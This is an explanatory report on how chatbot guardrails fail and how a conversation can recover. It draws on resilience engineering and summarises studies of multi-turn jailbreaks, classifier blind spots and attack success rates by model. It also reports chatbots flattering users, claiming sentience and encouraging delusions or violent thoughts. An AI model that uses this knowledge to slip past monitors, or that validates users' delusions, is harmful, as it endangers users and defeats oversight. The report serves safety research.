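# Designing language model safety for recovery after a guardrail has failed

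## What happens when a language model's safeguard fails during a conversation?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to users. Companies that offer these models as chatbots, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, do not want them to produce harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement to someone who is thinking of suicide. They therefore add safeguards, or guardrails, which are meant to prevent such output. These can be trained into the model or run around it as separate software.

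*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of research written for policymakers, reports that sophisticated attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about one of its strongest models, says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks. Most safety work tries to make the first harmful answer rarer. Recovery concerns the period after the model has begun or finished that answer, when the conversation is still open and the model, the software around it or the company can still change what happens next.

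### What goes into a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, adding each to the text so far and using all of that text to produce the next. The text available to the model is its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, separate from the model's training data, and puts its size at up to a million tokens. The unfinished reply counts towards that total.

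The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, a turn being one user message and the model's reply. OpenAI tells developers that each request is independent, so to continue a conversation, an application has to resend the earlier messages, including the model's replies. Some services store and resend the history automatically, but the model receives the same input either way. At the eighth turn, the input normally contains the seven earlier user messages, the model's seven replies, and the new user message.

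A harmful reply remains in the input to every later reply, so the model continues a text in which the assistant has already complied once. But the software that sends the conversation history to the model can also alter it. For instance, when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, Anthropic offers to replace the earlier part with an automatic summary, which may or may not keep the harmful passage.

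### Where the safeguards act

Refusal training is the first safeguard, applied before any user sends a request. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the highly rated ones. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. This training creates a tendency in the model's parameters; it does not add code that checks each answer against a rule. A model that refuses reliably in the situations its training covered can still comply in one the training missed.

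The remaining safeguards are mostly classifiers, smaller models that estimate how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical path for a request. The user's message goes to the chatbot and the classifier at the same time. The classifier labels the message, and the surrounding software uses the label to decide whether to end the conversation. If the conversation continues, the chatbot starts to write, and each token goes to the classifier as soon as it is generated, so the software can stop the answer partway through.

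An input filter checks the user's message, and an output monitor checks the model's answer. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, most open-source output monitors wait for the complete answer rather than checking it token by token. By then, a user watching the text appear may have read all of it.

Classifiers also differ in how much of a conversation they judge. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judges the output together with the input that led to it, because some answers look harmless until one sees the question. A conversation-level classifier judges the whole dialogue. OpenAI's reason for looking that far back is that a message that seems harmless on its own can be part of a harmful pattern.

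A classifier scores content, and the operator treats everything above a chosen threshold as harmful. Errors are either misses, where harmful content scores below the threshold, or false alarms, where harmless content scores above it. With the same classifier, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. When harmful messages are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. For example, a hypothetical service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 99 harmful messages and misses one, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

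Companies are open about the trade-off between blocking too much and blocking too little. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which is about users in mental distress, OpenAI admits that its classifiers let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how severe it was.

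A better classifier can ease the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, cutting the number of times the system handed a biology question to a less capable model by about 85%. On misses, it says only that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from looser criteria.

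### Jailbreaks, and failures without an attacker

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safeguards with specially designed prompts. In a single-turn jailbreak, the whole attempt is in one message, so an input filter can examine all of it at once. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detection, describes attacks in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content arrives only after earlier turns have built up enough context. A filter that scores each message separately can miss such an attack even if it scores every message correctly. The paper also cites a collection of 537 such conversations written by people, who exploited the coherence of a dialogue in ways that automated single-turn attacks do not reproduce.

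Jailbreaks also differ in scope. Anthropic notes that many unlock only one specific behaviour. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, where the same prompt unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Safeguards can also fail when the user isn't trying to defeat them. OpenAI acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates the company's own rules.

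Delusions are the best-documented example. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or validate its user even at the expense of accuracy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Because the participants had all reported harm, these figures don't describe chatbot use in general. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues leave open whether such claims keep people talking or result from long conversations. They also suggest that safeguards may weaken over many turns.

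Delusional spirals do not seem to require an unusually credulous user, at least in theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes and pairs this user with a chatbot that favours agreement. The user's mild suspicion can still grow into a firm belief, even if the chatbot states only true facts, because it can select the facts that confirm the suspicion. The behaviour also persists in models newer than those in the early press reports. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test histories from the transcripts of 18 users who had been through such spirals, and found that contemporary chatbots still show the same behaviours when they continue these conversations.

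The two kinds of failure require different responses afterwards. An attacker wants the failure to continue, and a model that stops can at best withhold the information it has not yet given. When a user has a growing delusion, the failure harms the user, and the harm usually builds over several replies. In that case, the model can do some good beyond stopping, by casting doubt on what its earlier replies endorsed.

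### Prevention, detection and recovery

Prevention keeps a harmful answer from reaching the user. Detection identifies a harmful answer while the model is producing it or after it has been sent. Recovery returns the model to safe behaviour after an unsafe response, either through the model's own correction or through outside intervention.

Detection and recovery can each happen without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists what an operator can do on finding a problem: log it, filter or change the content, flag the activity, shut the system down, or trigger some other failsafe. An operator who only logs the problem has detected the failure but has not changed the conversation. A model may also decline the next harmful request even though no monitor detected that it granted the last one. Prevention and recovery overlap when a monitor cuts off an answer halfway, because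 the user has already read the first half but never sees the second.

Recovery can occur at four points.

The earliest chance to recover comes while the model is still generating its response. The model may abandon a harmful passage it has begun and write a safe one instead (backtracking), or an outside system may return it to an earlier point in the text and have it generate again (rollback). *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, then tests them by starting them from unsafe reasoning of various lengths. If the model corrects itself while it is still reasoning, it may never write the harmful answer.

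By the next turn, the user already has the complete harmful answer. The model can still correct it or refuse to add to it.

After several unsafe turns, the correction may well come from outside the model. OpenAI has re-routed sensitive conversations to safer models. It has also tested what it calls safety summaries, which help the model take account of safety-relevant context, such as a warning sign, from much earlier when it writes the current reply.

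Service-wide recovery happens after the conversation ends and protects other people. OpenAI has human reviewers who can ban the accounts of users planning to harm others. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government responded on June 12, 2026 with export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. By Anthropic's account, the original bypass had produced only routine defensive security work, but the new classifier could not have undone the release of anything dangerous.

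### An eight-turn example

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) propose describing what happens within a conversation by labeling each reply safe or unsafe and reading the labels in order.

Suppose a user who has slept badly asks why the street lamp outside flickers. The model suggests an ageing bulb or loose wiring. The user wonders whether the flicker could be a message, and the model agrees that it could. It spends the next two turns helping to interpret the message. At the fifth turn it says that lamps do not send messages and suggests rest and a talk with a friend, and at the sixth it holds to that. The user is disappointed, and at the seventh turn the model goes back to interpreting the flicker as a message. At the eighth it stops doing so again.

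| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Event | | first failure | | | recovery | | relapse | recovery |

In the first failure, the model stays unsafe for three turns before it recovers, so the misalignment length is three. It then stays safe for two turns, which is the recovery duration, and relapses for one. Sorokoletova and colleagues call a recovery temporary if a new failure follows it and absolute if it lasts to the end of the conversation. The recovery at turn 8 counts as absolute only because the user stopped writing.

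Half of the eight replies are unsafe, as they would be in a conversation with four safe replies followed by four unsafe ones. A test that checks only whether the model ever failed would give both conversations the same score, even though the model returned to safe replies twice in the first and never did in the second.

The row of labels leaves out what the user was doing. If the user had asked at turn 5 which bulb to buy, a helpful answer about bulbs would also count as a recovery, even though nothing in that message prompted an unsafe answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues therefore also record whether the user's message at the moment of recovery was safe.

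The labels can also be wrong, since they usually come from a classifier. If the classifier misses the unsafe reply at turn 3, the three-turn failure is counted as two one-turn failures, separated by a recovery that never happened, and the conversation's average misalignment length drops from two turns to one. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that the model recovered at least once in 87 of the 202 conversations with an unsafe reply, but a classifier supplied those labels too, so that count could be wrong in the same way.

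## What does resilience engineering say about defences that fail?

Hospitals, airlines and power stations dealt with failed defences long before chatbots existed. Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how such organisations cope with events nobody planned for. David Woods, a professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, began developing it between 2000 and 2003 as part of the response to several NASA accidents. Fourteen researchers held its first symposium in Sweden in 2004.

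In *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, the prologue to the field's first book (2006), Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had often dominated safety work. After an accident, an organisation tries to stop that accident from happening again. Resilience engineers assume that some events will always fall outside the plan, so an organisation must also be able to deal with whatever gets past its defences.

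### Hollnagel's four abilities

The field's definition of resilience has changed. As Hollnagel recounts in *Resilience Engineering*, the 2006 book defined it as an organisation's ability to maintain or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 it had become the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that the required work continues. A chatbot's recovery after an unsafe reply fits the older definition best and is only a small part of what the field now studies.

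Hollnagel (2010) names four abilities that an organisation needs. It must respond to what happens, monitor short-term developments and threats, learn from past events by working out what happened and why, and anticipate threats and opportunities further ahead.

The abilities depend on one another. An organisation that can only monitor and respond will survive as long as it finishes each response before the next event, but every event takes it by surprise. If it also learns, it can change what it watches for and how it responds. If it anticipates events, it can act before they happen, though the effort may be wasted. The most advanced organisations in Hollnagel's scheme also anticipate how the world will react to their changes. Chatbot companies need this ability more than most organisations do, because when they block one jailbreak, attackers look for another.

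Hollnagel also describes a dilemma about when to intervene. An early intervention is easier to carry out but hard to justify, since little has gone wrong yet. Waiting makes it easier to justify but lets the situation deteriorate. The operator of an output monitor faces the same choice. Cutting off an answer after a few suspicious words stops more of the harm, but on weaker evidence.

### Woods's four meanings of resilience

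Woods (2015) found that people used the word "resilience" for four different things. An emergency department after a large train crash can illustrate them:

- **Rebound** is the return to normal after a shock. The department is running as usual again two days later.
- **Robustness** is the ability to absorb disturbances. The department has enough beds for the largest accident in its plans.
- **Graceful extensibility** is the ability to stretch when a surprise goes beyond those plans. Twice as many patients arrive as anyone expected, and the staff turn a corridor into a ward.
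- **Sustained adaptability** is the ability to keep adapting as conditions change. Over twenty years, the hospital reorganises the department again and again as the city grows.

Woods's own work focuses on graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines the opposite, brittleness, as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its limits. Refusal training can be brittle in this sense, because a model may comply fully in situations just outside those its training covered.

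Woods traces brittleness to three kinds of breakdown: a system runs out of capacity as problems pile up, its groups work at cross-purposes, or it sticks to methods that no longer fit. A chatbot company could suffer all three. The classifier in the earlier hypothetical example raises 10,098 flags a day, and if reviewers can handle only 10,000, urgent cases will wait in the queue. One team may raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms while another still counts on its old sensitivity. A classifier trained on last year's jailbreaks may also miss new ones.

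Woods considers companies that run large web services a better model. They accept small failures even at important times, because they learn from each one which skills and tools they need. Afterwards they hold a review that blames nobody, knowing that the next failure will probably look different.

Many organisations do not prepare like this. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) lists their usual excuses: surprises are rare, the prevention record is improving, and when something does go wrong, it is because staff broke the rules. They then enforce the rules more strictly, which discourages the initiative staff will need for the next surprise.

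### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, contrasts two definitions of safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. After an accident, investigators look for the part that failed, then remove the cause or add a barrier. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and investigators study ordinary work to learn why it usually succeeds.

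If one operation in 10,000 fails, a Safety-I investigation examines that one and ignores the other 9,999. Hollnagel and colleagues think this wastes the best evidence. They think doctors and nurses succeed because they adjust to conditions, not because they follow every procedure to the letter. Some public health systems technically have over 2,000 policies in force, and staff who applied all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt.

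The white paper also rejects the idea that each part of a system either works or fails. That criticism applies well to language models, because the same parameters produce safe and harmful replies, and no component breaks when a reply is harmful. A Safety-II study of chatbots would closely examine conversations that went right under pressure, including the 87 in which Sorokoletova and colleagues saw the model recover, to find what those conversations had in common.

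Hollnagel and colleagues don't want to abandon Safety-I. They accept that its methods still suit many accidents and propose combining the two.

### The Swiss cheese model and recovery-oriented computing

Two traditions outside resilience engineering also start from the fact that defences fail. The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, and others are weaknesses that designers or managers created long before.

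Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the Swiss cheese model as combining defence in depth, which means having several defences, with diversity, which means making them different from each other. Extra filters add little if they are similar, because their holes may be in the same places.

Hollnagel and colleagues class the Swiss cheese model as a Safety-I tool because investigators use it to reason backwards from an accident to its causes. A further limitation for chatbots is that the model stops when a hazard gets through the last layer of defence, which is when recovery begins.

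David Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford proposed recovery-oriented computing for internet services in 2002. They treated hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as inevitable and concentrated on repairing the damage quickly, for instance by restarting only the part that had failed or by letting an operator undo a mistake. They also introduced faults on purpose to check that recovery worked.

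Their reasoning relies on a standard formula for availability, the share of time for which a system is working:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. In a conversation, both can be counted in turns instead of hours. Suppose a chatbot averages 100 safe turns between failures and then needs 10 turns to recover. Its availability is 100/110, or 0.91. Doubling the safe stretch raises availability to 200/210, and halving the recovery time raises it to 100/105. Both equal 0.95 because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times.

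| | Safe turns between failures | Turns to recover | Availability | Failures per 1,000 turns | Unsafe turns per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 91 |
| Better prevention | 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 48 |
| Faster recovery | 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 48 |

The two improvements leave the same number of unsafe turns, but faster recovery leaves twice as many separate failures as the other improvement. The formula has no term for how bad each failure is. If a user's delusion grows a little with every unsafe reply, the number of unsafe turns is a fair measure of harm, and the two improvements reduce harm about equally. If the first unsafe reply contains a whole dangerous recipe, the number of failures matters more, and shortening them prevents almost no harm.

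Availability also means something different for a chatbot, which keeps answering after its safeguard fails, while a web server that is down gives its users nothing. A chatbot that refused everything would score a perfect 1 on the formula, since it would never give an unsafe reply.

Resilience engineers would object to the measure itself. According to *RAG*, a chapter on the Resilience Analysis Grid, resilience is something a system does, so it can't be measured by counting outcomes such as accidents. The grid assesses the four abilities instead.

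### How the ideas fit a chatbot service

Most of these concepts have a counterpart in a chatbot service, though few of them match exactly.

| Concept | Counterpart in a chatbot service | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Cutting off an answer, moving the conversation to a safer model, banning an account | Software usually applies a fixed rule, while hospital staff can improvise |
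| Monitor | Input filters, output monitors, conversation-level classifiers | Classifiers look for the kinds of harm that their developers defined |
| Learn | Retraining a classifier after someone reports a jailbreak | The company learns, but the model's parameters stay the same until the next round of training |
| Anticipate | Developers attacking their own model before release | They can try only the attacks that occur to them |
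| Rebound | A return to safe replies after an unsafe one | The user keeps the harmful reply, and it normally stays in the model's context |
| Robustness | Refusal training | It covers situations similar to those in the training |
| Graceful extensibility | Staff dealing with an incident for which they have no procedure | No automatic safeguard clearly does this |
| Sustained adaptability | Replacing safeguards year after year as models and attacks change | It depends on budgets and management as much as on software |
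| Slice of Swiss cheese | A single guardrail | Attackers search for the holes, while most hazards pass through by chance |
| Time to repair | Misalignment length | Some unsafe turns do far more harm than others |

The largest gap concerns the role of people. Woods calls catching surprises "a fundamentally human capability". Staff in space shuttle mission control, for example, practised handling anomalies while expecting that the next one would match none they had rehearsed. A rule that moves risky conversations to a safer model, by contrast, is written for a situation somebody has foreseen. In Woods's terms, the rule makes the service more robust but does not extend its capacity to handle surprises.

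A model's self-correction falls somewhere between a planned response and an improvised one. Nobody wrote the particular correction in advance, but the model may have learned to correct itself from training on similar cases. Self-correction would count as graceful extensibility only if it also worked on failures unlike those in the training.

People can't take over when a guardrail fails, because no company could have staff read millions of conversations as they happen. They mostly adapt more slowly, by making changes to the whole service. For example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later brought it back with a new classifier.

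Another gap is that resilience engineers mostly study accidents, equipment faults and sudden surges in demand, rather than deliberate attacks. They have also looked at armies recovering from surprise on the battlefield, and Woods mentions ransomware. But unlike an emergency department's patients, jailbreakers look for weak points in the defences and design new attacks to exploit them. A chatbot's mean time to failure is therefore not stable, because it can drop overnight when somebody publishes a new method.

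### Two objections

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, edited the field's first book with Hollnagel and Woods but has since become a severe critic of Safety-II. In *Safety III* (2020), she argued that Safety-I bears very little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least 70 years. In *Safety-III* (2026), she adds that purely reactive safety has never existed. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an infection.

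Leveson also finds "going right" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste. Likewise, a chatbot could answer more questions well this year than last while encouraging more delusions. In her view, success also teaches little, because a long run without accidents makes people overconfident while the risk stays the same.

Leveson's alternative is to design safety in. Engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then to make it rarer, and only as a last resort to limit the damage. For example, hospital staff can connect a feeding tube to the wrong line, with serious consequences. Making the connectors incompatible eliminates the hazard. Policies and careful practice only make the mistake rarer, and an alarm limits the damage by letting staff reverse the mistake in time.

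For chatbots, this ranking would put recovery at the bottom. But Leveson also writes that the safest design usually prevents the hazard as far as possible and provides a way to reverse it before harm results. She therefore mostly agrees with Hollnagel and colleagues about combining prevention and recovery, and disagrees more about which deserves the effort.

The best option in Leveson's ranking is also often unavailable for language models. The nearest equivalent of the incompatible connectors would be a model that never learned the dangerous material because its developer removed it from the training data. That might work for weapon designs, but it cannot work for delusional conversations, where the harmful replies consist of ordinary encouragement. Designing safety in also requires engineers to know where the system will operate, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is typically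 unknown for general-purpose models. Leveson's ranking is still the right default, but it helps little with hazards that nobody knows how to design out.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) argue in *Variability* that the belief that people will cope with surprises reduces the emphasis on preventing them. If resilience includes bouncing back from failure, it has no real limit. A society that can rebuild a collapsed highway bridge is in that sense resilient to bridge collapses, but it should not therefore accept bridges with a significant chance of collapsing. Learning by error and correction also requires the error to happen first, and it may kill the people on the bridge.

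The International Risk Governance Center, which published both of Woods's essays, shares some of this concern. Its guide to resilience, IRGC (2018), lists failure to discourage inappropriate risk-taking as one possible drawback of resilience.

Woods describes the opposite mistake, in which organisations cite their prevention record as a reason not to prepare for surprises. Both mistakes are plausible, and Ale and colleagues themselves want to combine the approaches so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. They also think Safety-II may suit AI better than it suits simpler machines, because systems that adapt to their surroundings behave less predictably.

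A company can guard against the Delft problem by reporting its safeguards' failure rate and its recovery time as separate figures. Availability alone would hide the problem. If the chatbot in the earlier example failed after 50 safe turns instead of 100 but recovered in 5 turns instead of 10, its availability would still be 0.91, although it would fail twice as often.

### Who has applied these ideas to AI

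Safety engineers have begun to apply this thinking to AI. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York published a white paper on guardrails around the start of 2025, calling them a growing trend in discussions of AI risk. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls, want AI developers to consider recovery both before and after a situation escalates. They criticise company and government safety frameworks for relying on changes to the model itself, which they compare to having a fox guard the henhouse. In critical systems, when engineers can't vouch for a component, they add another to compensate, such as a separate guard that checks the first component's behaviour while it runs.

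Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, draw on a catalogue of more than 100 risk-reduction strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields. One is fail-safe design, in which software enters a safe state, such as handing over to a human, when something unusual happens. The catalogue also has a category for opponents who adapt, with strategies such as deception and randomisation from military science and game theory. These strategies help address resilience engineering's weakness in dealing with adversaries. But the only trial the paper reports, on a system that had to avoid false statements, involved no attackers.

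The most ambitious proposal is *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Chinese universities. It calls for AI that can withstand known threats (resistance) and can recover from unforeseen ones and adapt (resilience). The paper takes these terms from ecology and compares its approach to an immune system. Fast safety models would react in real time, slower ones would check and reason, and a simulated "wind tunnel" would expose the system to attacks. If the system crossed a red line, a "reset-and-recover" procedure would halt it, redraw its safety margin and rebuild it from trusted components.

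This kind of recovery rebuilds a whole AI system, and a single conversation would normally end long before the rebuild finished. It also assumes that developers can verify whether a system is within its safety margin. That is difficult because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. Sun and colleagues concede that the comparison with biology has limits, because organisms can tolerate individual failures but an advanced AI system might make a catastrophic error that nobody can reverse.

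Experiments are rarer than proposals. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), which cites Patterson's work as a forerunner, tested AI agents that do technical tasks on a computer. Agarwal and Jain wrote short instructions that appear when an agent reaches a situation that preceded a past failure. On 14 tasks, the agents succeeded in 61% of attempts with these instructions, 39% without them, and 36% with generic advice to review the work, given at the same moments. The sample is small, and the true advantage over generic advice could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 46 percentage points. The failures were also unfinished tasks, not harmful answers. Still, the result suggests that interrupting a model does little unless the message addresses what is going wrong.

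In the talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns of automated agents that are "strong and wrong", meaning that they act correctly according to their model of the world but cannot detect that the world has changed.

Woods's evidence comes from Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Systems meant to handle failures sometimes failed themselves. Missed problems delayed or misled the crew's diagnosis, and false alarms could prompt pilots to do the wrong thing. Some automatic systems compensated for another system's malfunction until the aircraft was in an unusual state, which made recovery even harder for the crew. Automatic recovery in a chatbot could cause similar problems. For example, if the software replaces harmful answers, reviewers who see only the replacements may not notice that the model is failing more often.

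## How does safety change over a long conversation, and does one failure make the next more likely?

The availability formula uses averages, so it treats a chatbot's fiftieth reply as no riskier than its first. Quick recovery shortens a failure, but it also prevents some later failures only if one unsafe reply makes another more likely.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Multi-turn safety tests commonly use conversations of three to ten turns, and the attacker generally stops once the model complies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations and kept labelling replies after the first unsafe one.

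The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice, such as drug doses, and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable than the other. This user kept pursuing the request but had no special jailbreak techniques. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

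Salmani and Lewis measure a conversation's length by its depth, which counts messages from zero. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's first reply is at depth 1, and the user's next message is at depth 2, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. They also call these conversations 11 and 101 turns long, but counting a user message and its reply as one turn gives 6 and 51.

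Salmani and Lewis generated the short conversations as branching trees. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two alternative messages in answer to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11. Each tree had 2,048 complete paths, and they generated ten trees for each model and request. The number of paths doubles with every message, so they couldn't do the same for long conversations and instead ran 2,500 unbranched conversations to depth 101 for each model and request.

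The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

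Most of the decline happens early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points between its first and sixth replies and another 18 over the next 45 replies.

The first-reply figures rest on very little data. Each tree has only two replies at depth 1, so ten trees have 20, and 85% means that 17 were safe. A model that is safe 20 times out of 20 could plausibly still fail one time in seven. There are far more replies at depth 11, but they aren't independent, because all those in a tree descend from the same two first replies. Even so, the drop is much too large to be chance variation in a small sample, and it appears in all six rows. With only two requests, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, the study can show that such a decline happens but not how common it is.

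### Is the history to blame?

The simulated user could have caused the decline by getting better at eliciting unsafe replies. To check, Salmani and Lewis ran the user's messages through the same classifier. Many early messages were unsafe, but after depth 30 to 40, about half or more were safe for much of the remaining conversation. A model that reacted only to the latest message should then have given safer replies, but the replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis therefore suspect that the earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies, which stay in the context, influence what the model writes next.

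They also point out a weakness in this argument. A user can pursue a harmful aim with a message that looks harmless. "What comes next?" is an innocent question on its own, but after a model has given half a set of dangerous instructions, it is a request for the other half. Once the model has started to comply, the user no longer needs to mention the harmful subject, so messages may look safer because the model has complied.

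That objection weakens their evidence, but the conversation history can still matter. "What comes next?" is a harmful request only because the model has already supplied the first half of a harmful answer. An unsafe reply can therefore make another more likely either by changing how the model behaves or by giving the user something to build on. We can't tell from the classifier's labels which of these happened.

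Using a single judge is a more serious problem. Salmani and Lewis warn that a classifier that reads the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly adversarial content. It might then mark a harmless late reply as unsafe. This error would grow with the length of the conversation, so measured safety could decline even if the model's behaviour never changed. They mention comparing labels made with and without the earlier conversation, which would test this, but report no figures from the comparison.

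The medical request is especially exposed to this problem because the line between general information and improper advice is unclear, and human reviewers might draw it elsewhere. It scored lower than the weapons request for every model at both later points. But the weapons request leaves less room for interpretation, and its share of safe replies also fell below half by the fifty-first reply.

### Commercial models

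A small test of stronger models found almost the opposite pattern. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) set an attacking model against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each received five harmful requests, in separate conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models also served as judges, scoring every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A conversation counted as a failure when at least two judges gave a reply 4 or more.

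Four of the 15 conversations failed, three in the first round and one in the second. The failure rate was therefore 20% in first rounds (3 of 15) and 1% in later rounds (1 of 100). In the other eleven conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled at refusal.

The models may have recognised a persistent attacker and become firmer. But the pattern could also arise if some requests succeed more easily than others. The easy ones would succeed at once and end their conversations, so only the hard ones would reach the later rounds.

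The attacking model may also have weakened as the conversations went on, which would make the model it was attacking look safer. In Owiredu-Ashley's trial runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker gradually abandoned its objective after about 15 turns, adopted the other model's friendly tone and began thanking it for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and shortened the conversations to limit it, but the attacker still refused to write an attack in three rounds of the final test, all against Gemini.

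Salmani and Lewis's simulated user was an ordinary model playing a part, so it may have drifted in the same way. That would explain why its messages became safer. The user would also be less likely to have caused the decline in the other model's replies, unless the classifier was giving harmless small talk lower scores because of what came before it.

*ADVERSA* includes only one conversation for each model and request, so it provides little evidence about how safety changes before a failure. It provides no evidence about what happens afterward, because every conversation ended at the first failure.

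Cisco has run much larger tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares 15 closed models from five companies on single-turn attacks and on multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the models faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models.

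| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

A low single-turn failure rate does not guarantee a low multi-turn failure rate. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often under multi-turn attack. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model, since turning on reasoning roughly halved Grok's multi-turn failures.

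All three of the Amazon Nova models tested did much better against multi-turn attacks than against single-turn ones, although an attacker with several turns should do at least as well as one with a single message. The most likely reason is that the two tests used different prompts. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and some of the single prompts may have exploited the Nova models' weak points. If so, the gaps for the other models are also partly due to the choice of prompts, not just the number of turns.

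The multi-turn figures count attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, so the figures are not the share of conversations that went wrong. Cisco also tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products.

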